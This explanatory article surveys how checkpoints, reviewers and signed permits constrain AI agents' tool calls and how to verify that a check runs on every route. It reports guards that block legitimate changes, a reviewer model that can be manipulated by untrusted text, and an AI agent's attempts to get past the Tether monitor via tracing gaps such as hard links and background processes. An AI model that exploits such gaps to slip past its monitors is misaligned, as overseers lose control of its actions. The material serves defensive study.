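The cancellation gate produced nearly all the benefit. The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, regardless of route or order, so better coverage would not have helped. Even correct refusals didn't always lead to success. On one task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

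The gates did not improve success on the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already enforce many of the rules. Success on eight tasks fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, but the drop could be due to chance, and the researchers attribute it largely to a bug in a gate. They wrote the airline gates using the same tasks they tested them on, so those gates might do worse on new tasks.

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, put a second language model in the same position. Before any call that would change a record, it reads the conversation, the policy and a checklist for that tool. It then approves the call or explains what the agent must do first. They compared it with ToolGuard, a system of generated code that can look up records but can't read the conversation. The figures below are the share of 50 airline tasks that each agent completed in all four attempts:

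| Agent's model | Policy in the instructions only | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

ToolGuard made two of the three agents worse because it blocked too many legitimate changes. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it blocked 78.5% of attempted changes, and the agent completed five of the 26 tasks that required a change, down from 13.

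PolicyGuard's advantage came mainly from refusals. A checkpoint can stop a wrong cancellation, but the agent still has to work out the right one. With PolicyGuard, all three agents succeeded every time on the 24 tasks where they should refuse. GPT 5.4 still completed only five of the 26 tasks that required a change, the same as without a guard.

GPT 5.4 reached 50% when it reviewed its own calls with the same policy and checklist, which suggests that a separate reviewer helps more than self-review. But PolicyGuard's gain was just one task out of 114 in retail and one out of 114 in telecom.

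### Context, delay and a single point of failure

A common objection to late checks is that they have too little information, and Kang and colleagues prove a version of this. For example, the same booking request can follow a conversation in which the customer confirmed the details or one in which they didn't. A check that receives only the request must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

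They also calculate the cost of the missing history. Let *A* be the proposed call, *H* the history before it, and *p(H, A)* the probability that the call complies with the policy. A check that sees only *A* can at best estimate the average of *p* over all the histories that lead to that call. Its expected squared error is then higher than that of a check with the full history by:

*E[Var(p(H, A) | A)]*

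The extra error is the average variation in *p* among histories that end in the same call. Suppose 80% of identical calls follow a confirmation, and those are the ones that comply. The extra error is then 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Approving every call would be wrong 20% of the time, and more computation on the call alone couldn't lower that rate.

The proof limits what a check can do without the history, but a check beside the effect can still receive it. In an experiment with GPT 5.4, Kang and colleagues kept the reviewer in the same place but removed the conversation from its input. On tasks that required a change, none of the 104 runs succeeded, compared with 26% when the reviewer could read the conversation. They counted 29 requirements, out of 43 in the airline policy, that depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup.

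Giving the reviewer more context introduces other errors. In one case, the reviewer rejected "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment" because it wasn't the literal word "yes". In another, it accepted the agent's unsupported claim that a gift card would cover a fare, and only the airline's own payment check stopped the change. A reviewer that reads untrusted text can also be manipulated, as Kairos's oracle was. Simple code is safer for rules that depend only on the amount or the account number.

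A checkpoint on tool calls doesn't cover what the agent tells the customer, so replies need their own check. For example, PolicyGuard doesn't inspect a promise of compensation if the agent makes it without calling a tool.

The delay depends on what the check does. ARM took under a millisecond per call in its small test, compared with at least 100 milliseconds for a typical model call. PolicyGuard added an average of 13 seconds per task with GPT 5.4, 19 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 45 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures include the extra conversation after refusals. With GPT 5.4, a task took about 40% longer and cost roughly one cent more.

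Using a smaller model as the reviewer removed nearly all of GPT 5.4's delay, but the success rate fell from 58% to 52%. Under deny wins, the order of the checks doesn't affect the verdict, so the shop can also save time by running the simple rules first and calling the slower reviewer only for requests they approve.

A mistake at the checkpoint still affects every route, though the shop can run several checks there. If two checks each miss 5% of bad refunds and their errors are unrelated, together they miss 0.25%. But their errors may well be related, as they were when LiteLLM's guardrails all relied on the same faulty code to extract text.

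Putting the checks in one place also makes them easier to inspect, as Anderson wanted. ARM's enforcement code is only about 910 lines long. But even a small program can crash. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* fail open, so when one hits an error, it records the error and lets the action proceed. That is tolerable in an experiment, but it would be risky for a shop with no other check on refunds. A daily refund cap set with the payment company would limit the loss, since it wouldn't depend on the checkpoint's code or server.

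## How to verify that a check runs on every path

A checkpoint in front of the payment company protects the shop only if every refund passes through it. Developers can check this in the source code before release, in the configuration at start-up, in tests, and in the records of a running system. Each of these methods reveals only some of the paths that bypass the checkpoint.

### Deleting the check and searching for a route

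A program can test whether a check runs on every path to an effect by deleting the check from a graph of the software and searching from every entry point. If the search still reaches the effect, at least one path skips the check.

Suppose the shop now has a fifth route, which resumes a refund after a manager has approved it. The code makes these calls:

- The chat window, the phone app and the email inbox call `handle_message`, which calls `refund_check`, which calls `dispatch`.
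- The nightly job and the resumed approvals call `dispatch` directly.
- `dispatch` calls `issue_refund`, which contacts the payment company.

With `refund_check` deleted, the searches from the chat window, the app and the inbox stop at `handle_message`, but the other two still reach `issue_refund`. The program can also print each search's route, so the developer knows which call to change. The search is fast enough to repeat after every code change.

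Building the graph is harder than searching it. A dispatcher picks a function by name while the program runs, so a tool that only reads the source code may not be able to identify which function `dispatch` calls. If the tool leaves the connection out, the test can report that the check covers every path when it doesn't. If the tool connects `dispatch` to every function, the test reports paths that no run could take. The graph also covers only the program itself, so it wouldn't include a shell command that starts the shop's refund script.

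The shop can also look for missing routes by listing every program, server and person that holds a copy of the payment company's key, since nobody can pay a refund without it. The refund script would be on that list even if it was missing from the graph. The shop still needs the graph to find new callers of `dispatch`, because the program that contains them already holds the key and would be on the list anyway.

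### Two studies of Linux's authorization hooks

In 2002, three IBM researchers published two studies that looked for missing checks in the Linux kernel. They first used tools that logged a running kernel, then also analysed its source code. Developers were adding Linux Security Modules, a framework whose authorization hooks let an administrator load a stricter security policy, and had placed the hooks throughout the kernel by hand.

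*Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement* (Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger, 2002) examined the code without running it. For each variable that refers to a protected object, such as a file or a network socket, every path from the function that sets the variable to the functions that operate on it had to contain a security check. The variable could not be reassigned after the check, and in the function containing the check, every operation had to follow it.

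CQUAL, a tool that adds labels to the types in a C program, automated most of this. Every protected object started as `unchecked`, every function that operated on one required a `checked` object, and only a security check could change the label. If an object could reach an operation while still `unchecked`, CQUAL reported a type error, much as a compiler does when a program passes text to a function that takes a number.

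The researchers used a version of CQUAL that gave each variable one label that never changed, so they wrote scripts that introduced a new variable after each check. They separately confirmed that no branch or loop could let the program skip the check.

The analysis covered four parts of Linux 2.4.9:

| Part of the kernel | Warnings at first | After excluding harmless functions |
|---|---|---|
| File system | 73 | 37 |
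| Memory management | 18 | 14 |
| Networking | 431 | 73 |
| Communication between processes | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 524 | 126 |

Most of the warnings were false alarms. Many came from functions that only initialize an object or count its users, and excluding those functions removed about three-quarters of the total. People had to identify the harmless functions by hand, but could probably reuse the list for later versions of the kernel.

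The researchers showed that at least one warning came from a real flaw. The kernel checked a file, then looked it up again by its number before acting on it, and by then the number could refer to a different file. Developers have since fixed the flaw. Zhang and colleagues noted that tests with well-behaved programs would be unlikely to find such a flaw, because those programs don't normally change which file a number refers to.

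Even a clean result would not have proved that every path was checked. The analysis left out global variables, which made up less than 2% of protected objects, and it could wrongly classify an unchecked object as checked if the program had taken that object from a field of another object. It also assumed that programs could reach protected data only through the types on the researchers' list.

For the runtime study, Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002), in *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework*, modified the compiler so that a running kernel logged every protected operation, and they recorded every authorization too. They assumed that developers had placed most hooks correctly, so an operation with unusual authorizations was probably a mistake. One of their rules was that the route must not affect the authorization:

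*A(o, e, p) = A(o, e, q)*

Here *A* is the set of authorizations that apply to operation *o* during event *e* (such as a system call with particular inputs), and *p* and *q* are any two routes to the operation. The shop could apply the same rule to its refunds. If refunds from the chat window have the refund check's approval and refunds from the nightly job don't, something is wrong, even if nobody has written down which checks a refund needs.

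Several of the gaps were on alternative routes to an operation whose main route had a check. For example, the kernel checked the usual call for setting a process's groups, but not an older 16-bit version. Most of the older versions converted their inputs and called the new ones, which contained the hooks, but this one set the groups itself. The kernel also checked direct changes to the setting that determines which process receives signals about a file, but two other routes could change it without that check.

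Both studies also found that the kernel rechecked authorization on each ordinary read of a file, but not when a program read a file it had already mapped into memory. Developers patched the other gaps from the runtime study but addressed this one with a policy that files needing authorization for every read must not be mapped.

Logging records only what happens while it is on. LMBench, a standard set of performance tests, ran only about 20% of the kernel's code, so Edwards and colleagues also ran a security scanner, compiled the kernel, used the system normally and wrote their own test programs. They still analysed only the file system in detail. The static analysis could examine code that no test had run, but it produced far more false alarms and couldn't easily determine which authorization an operation needed.

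### Assertions at start-up and on each request

A program can also inspect its own configuration when it starts and stop if a required check is missing. The shop could label each tool by whether it moves money, and set the agent not to start if a tool that moves money lacked the refund check or if any tool had no label. A colleague who added a store-credit tool would then have to decide whether it moves money before the agent could run.

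The nuclear plant simulator in *NRT-Bench* stops in this way when a guardrail layer depends on another that is missing, whereas Anthropic's SDK only warns about a shadowed callback. A warning is less disruptive than a stop, but it only helps if someone reads it.

ASP.NET Core, Microsoft's web framework, raises an error when a page requires authorization but the authorization middleware hasn't run. According to *AuthorizationMiddleware.cs*, a file in the framework's source code, the middleware marks a request if the request's endpoint is already known. Before running the endpoint's code, *EndpointMiddleware.cs* raises the error if the endpoint has authorization metadata but the request has no mark. The error message explains where to add the middleware.

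Checking for the mark also catches middleware placed in the wrong order. If a developer places authorization before routing, the authorization middleware runs before an endpoint has been selected, so it leaves no mark. Because the mark is kept in the server's memory, a visitor can't supply it in a header, as was possible with Next.js.

The error appears when a request reaches the endpoint, not when the program starts, so a page that nobody opened during testing could go live with the fault. Its first visitor would get an error instead of an unprotected page. The shop can find such faults before the site opens by having a script request every page once.

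Developers can also turn the error off with an option called `SuppressCheckForUnhandledSecurityMetadata`. More importantly, a page whose developer forgot to require authorization has no authorization metadata, so it runs without an error. Qt's *C#-CWE-862* describes a code-analysis rule that addresses this second problem. The rule requires every public controller method (code that handles a web request) to be marked as either needing authorization or open to anonymous visitors. It also tests whether the program adds authorization before it maps any endpoints.

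Checks at start-up can also find rules that would never work. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to turn a written policy into rules for a gate in front of an agent's tools. The gate tests the rules for several defects whenever it loads them. In one set of rules, it removed a rule that required users to log in before the agent used any of 14 airline tools. None of those tools could log a user in, so the rule would have blocked every call.

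However, the gate tests for deadlocks one rule at a time, so it doesn't detect when two rules each guard the tool that would satisfy the other. It will load both rules without reporting an error, and neither tool will be usable.

### Sending a marker down every route

Static analysis and start-up checks examine how a program is put together, but they don't show whether a particular request is blocked. A tester can find out by sending a harmless request that the check must always refuse. For the shop, this could be a one-penny refund on a made-up order, `TEST-0001`, which the refund check is permanently set to reject. The tester sends it through all five routes, using the payment company's test system so that no money can move.

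A language model might not request the refund, and then the test wouldn't show whether the check runs. The tester can avoid this by replacing the model with a short script that always requests the refund.

Even a blocked marker is weak evidence by itself, because something else may have blocked it. The payment company's test system might reject any order it doesn't recognize, for example. The tester should therefore send the marker again with the check disabled and compare the results:

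| Check on | Check disabled | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| blocked | goes through | the check blocks the marker on this route |
| blocked | blocked | something else blocks it, so the test needs a better marker |
| goes through | goes through | the check is skipped here, or fails to recognize the marker |

A related test disables the check and runs the shop's existing tests. At least one test for each route should fail. If all the tests for the email inbox still pass, none of them depends on the check, and an update could remove it from that route without anyone noticing. Disabling each of three checks separately on each of five routes would take 15 runs. At ten minutes each, they would take two and a half hours, which is reasonable for an overnight job.

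ASP.NET Core's own tests include one of this kind. The test, in *EndpointMiddlewareTest.cs*, leaves out the authorization middleware for an endpoint that requires authorization and passes only if the error appears.

Disabling a check is the simplest change to try. *Agenra* reports on 67 smaller changes to an agent's policy. Seven were invalid, and 31 of the other 60 did not change the analysis's overall verdicts. A change with no visible effect may be harmless, or the tests may not include the case where it matters, so someone has to look at each such change.

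The marker also needs to appear everywhere the check is supposed to look. LiteLLM's guardrails ran on requests in one format but received empty text, and the Core Rule Set tested only the last part of a form. The shop should therefore put markers in the customer's message, attachments and tool results, and test both streamed replies and replies sent whole. If each of the five routes has three places for a marker and two kinds of reply, there are 30 combinations, which is few enough to test them all.

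*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) uses a more automated version of this idea. Tether runs an agent's command in a disposable copy of the file system, traces what the command does, and keeps the results only if a policy allows them. To test the tracing, the researchers generate a flow of data between files, work out the correct verdict directly from it, and then carry out the same flow with randomly chosen mechanisms, such as a copying program or a chain of commands. If Tether's verdict differs from the correct one, the tracing has probably missed something on that route. Like the shop's marker test, this one can cover only the routes and mechanisms that its author thought to include.

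### Why random requests are a weak test

It may seem easier to pick several hundred requests at random and confirm that the check ran on each. But a rarely used route can easily escape such a test. Suppose the resumed approvals account for 0.2% of refund requests, or 20 of the shop's 10,000 a day, and skip the check. The chance that none of 500 randomly chosen requests used that route is:

*0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37*

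So more than a third of the time, the test would find nothing wrong. Larger samples help, but slowly:

| Requests tested | Chance of missing the route |
|---|---|
| 500 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 14% |
| 1,500 | 5% |
| 2,300 | 1% |

These figures assume that the tester can tell from the records whether the check ran. If the tester can only see whether the shop paid a refund, a request reveals the gap only if it used the route and deserved a refusal. If one refund request in a hundred deserves a refusal, 0.002% of requests meet both conditions. A random test of 500 requests would then miss the gap 99% of the time, and the tester would need about 150,000 requests to reduce that to 5%. The tester could find the gap with one request by sending a marker down the route.

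If the check ran on all 500 randomly sampled requests, the shop can conclude with 95% confidence that it misses less than about 0.6% of requests, which could still be nearly 60 a day.

The calculation also depends on sampling from all the traffic. A test suite that sends every request through the chat window will never reach the nightly job, however many requests it sends. Edwards and colleagues recorded only one system call in 20 to keep their logs manageable, and noticed no loss of information because their benchmarks repeated the same calls many times. But a call made only once would have had a 95% chance of going unrecorded.

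Random testing is more useful for varying the content of requests within a known route, where there are too many possibilities to list. It shouldn't replace a test of each route.

### Matching each effect to a verdict

Once the system is running, the shop can compare the refunds that were issued with those the check approved. Suppose the payment company's own records list 1,000,000 refunds over a little more than three months, and the shop finds a matching approval for 999,400 of them. The shop then has to explain the other 600, about six a day.

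The shop has to match each payment to its own approval, because the totals can agree even when some payments skipped the check. If the check also approved 600 refunds that the shop never paid, perhaps because customers cancelled them, there would be 1,000,000 approvals and 1,000,000 payments. To match them, the shop can give each verdict a unique number, put that number in the payment's reference field, and look it up when the payment appears in the payment company's records. The approval must also be for the same order and amount as the payment, and must come before it.

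An unmatched refund doesn't necessarily mean that the system skipped a check. The 600 might turn out to include:

- 350 from an afternoon when the logging server failed, so the check may have run without leaving a record
- 190 second payments, which the agent made after a timeout using a verdict that had already covered the first
- 60 from a support engineer's script, with no verdict at all

Only the last group of refunds clearly skipped the check, but the second also cost the shop money. These records don't show whether the first group was checked, so the shop might treat those refunds as unchecked and review them.

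Matching records to the right piece of work can be difficult. The kernel that Edwards and colleagues studied had no unique number for each event in progress, so they recorded when each event began and ended, and assigned the operations and authorizations in between to that event. An agent framework can avoid much of this difficulty by creating a unique number when a request arrives and passing it to every later step.

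Unlike tests of known routes, matching finds routes that nobody knew about, but it needs a record kept outside the agent's own system. The payment company keeps one for refunds, and the shop could use the mail server's log for replies to customers.

### Tools that won't run without a verdict

The shop can also have the refund tool match each refund to a verdict before paying it, so that a refund without one fails instead of appearing in a report the next day. When the check approves a call, it issues a permit that contains the tool's name, the exact arguments, a unique number and an expiry time. It signs the permit with a secret key that the agent doesn't have. Before contacting the payment company, the tool confirms that the signature is genuine, the arguments match and the permit hasn't been used. It then marks the permit as used.

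If the check approved £40 for order 4417, the tool would refuse to pay £400, or to pay £40 for a different order. The nightly job would fail on its first night because it had no permit, and someone would have to send it through the check.

This makes verification much simpler because the shop can test whether the tool rejects a missing, altered, expired or used permit, instead of tracing every route to the tool. Those tests don't change when a developer adds a sixth route. But the arrangement works only if the tool alone holds the payment company's key.

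*Agenra* includes a similar system for calls that need a reviewer's approval. Each permit covers one operation with particular arguments and identifies the stored values behind them. If the agent edits a report after the reviewer has approved sending it, the permit no longer works. The permit also fails if the agent produces an identical report, because the new copy has a new identity. This is stricter than many applications need, but the monitor doesn't need a rule for when two values are close enough.

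The monitor uses up the permit before it calls the tool, so retrying after a failure requires a new approval. That can be inconvenient, but for refunds it is a sensible precaution against paying twice.

*Agenra* proves that every protected call made through its monitor has passed the policy and used a matching permit. The proof assumes that no protected call can bypass the monitor, that only trusted code issues permits, and that the monitor handles one call at a time.

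### What three systems proved, assumed and measured

Formal proof can remove much of the doubt about how a policy behaves, but a proof about the policy engine doesn't prove that every call reaches it. Let *R* be the set of actions that reach the engine and *E* the set of actions that take effect. A proof can establish that the engine applies its policy correctly to everything in *R*. The shop needs this to be true of everything in *E*, which requires a further condition:

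*E ⊆ R*

Every action must reach the engine before it takes effect. If 200 of the shop's 10,000 daily refund calls bypass the engine, even a correct proof applies only to the other 9,800.

Three systems from 2026 combine proofs, assumptions and tests in different ways:

| System | Established in advance | Taken on trust | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS, by Yu and colleagues | each rule is free of certain listed defects, with no formal proof of enforcement | the rules mean what the written policy means, and every tool call reaches the gate | violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of changes in airline tasks, and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail tasks |
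| *Agenra* | proofs about usage limits, the origins of values and one-use permits | the Python code around the core, the declared effects of each tool, and complete mediation | certified all 21 policy revisions that kept existing workflows, and none of 30 that broke one |
| Tether, by Sistla and colleagues | proofs that rule order doesn't matter, that nothing can override a required policy, and that the test policy has seven safety properties | the tracing layer reports every relevant action | blocked all 344 attacks within its scope, and wrongly stopped 4.7% of ordinary runs |

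NOMOS shows how a rule can fail even when the gate runs on every call. Its automatic tests found structural defects in 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline tasks and 7 of 53 for retail. Some of these rules would have permanently blocked legitimate work. In separate tests on AgentDojo, some prohibitions would never have applied because they checked an argument the tool doesn't have. On one group of AgentDojo tasks, correcting such a rule reduced the number of attacks that ran from 15 in 105 to none, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 57.1% to 14.3%.

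Yu and colleagues traced the 40 violations that remained in the retail tasks. In 26 cases, no rule covered the relevant part of the policy. Another 13 occurred because the rule requiring a customer's confirmation didn't cover the tool for changing the customer's address. In the last case, the rules blocked the call when the researchers replayed it, but the live gate had let it through. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy, which is the kind that matching effects to verdicts should reveal.

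The size of the improvement depends partly on how strictly one reads the policy. If a single "yes" from the customer can cover a group of announced changes, violations fell from 36.8% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 13.6% to 5.3% in retail. The gate also reduced the number of changes the airline agent made from 353 to 116.

*Agenra* deals with a problem that testing one request at a time can miss. Suppose the shop's agent has two permissions. The first allows one refund on order B, and the second allows one refund on order A, so the agent can refund A and then B. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either order. The monitor uses the first permission that fits, so a refund on A now uses up the widened permission and leaves nothing for B. This blocks a legitimate sequence, and it also lets the agent wrongly refund A twice, once under each permission. Each order still has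 a permission that covers it, so a single refund on either one still goes through.

The researchers wrote the 51 test revisions themselves, so the perfect result may not carry over to policies in general. They also state that none of their proofs verifies the complete integration. In one test, they registered a tool with fewer effects than it had. The proven core worked correctly with the information it received, but the monitor still allowed a deletion that the registration didn't mention.

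Tether has less need for such declarations because it observes what a command does. Its proofs hold for sequences of actions of any length. For example, if a run starts without secret data, no allowed sequence can bring any into the agent's working context. Its rules can also be in any order, as in Cedar.

The measured results need more caution because the 344 attacks include only those in which every action ran in the foreground and was of a kind Tether could model. Sistla and colleagues estimate that no formal monitor could judge 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other, because that would require understanding what the agent wrote. Tether also stops tracing a command when the foreground command ends, so a policy has to block background processes if it can't follow them. And the researchers refined their policy using runs from the benchmarks, which probably helped keep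 the false alarm rate low.

They also had an AI agent try to get past Tether on ten tasks in a small simulated environment, all of which Tether should have been able to control. Attacks succeeded 40% of the time against an early version and never against the third version. By then, the researchers had fixed gaps in the tracing layer, including one in how it handled hard links, which give a file a second name. The proofs assume that the tracing layer is correct, so they could not have revealed these gaps.
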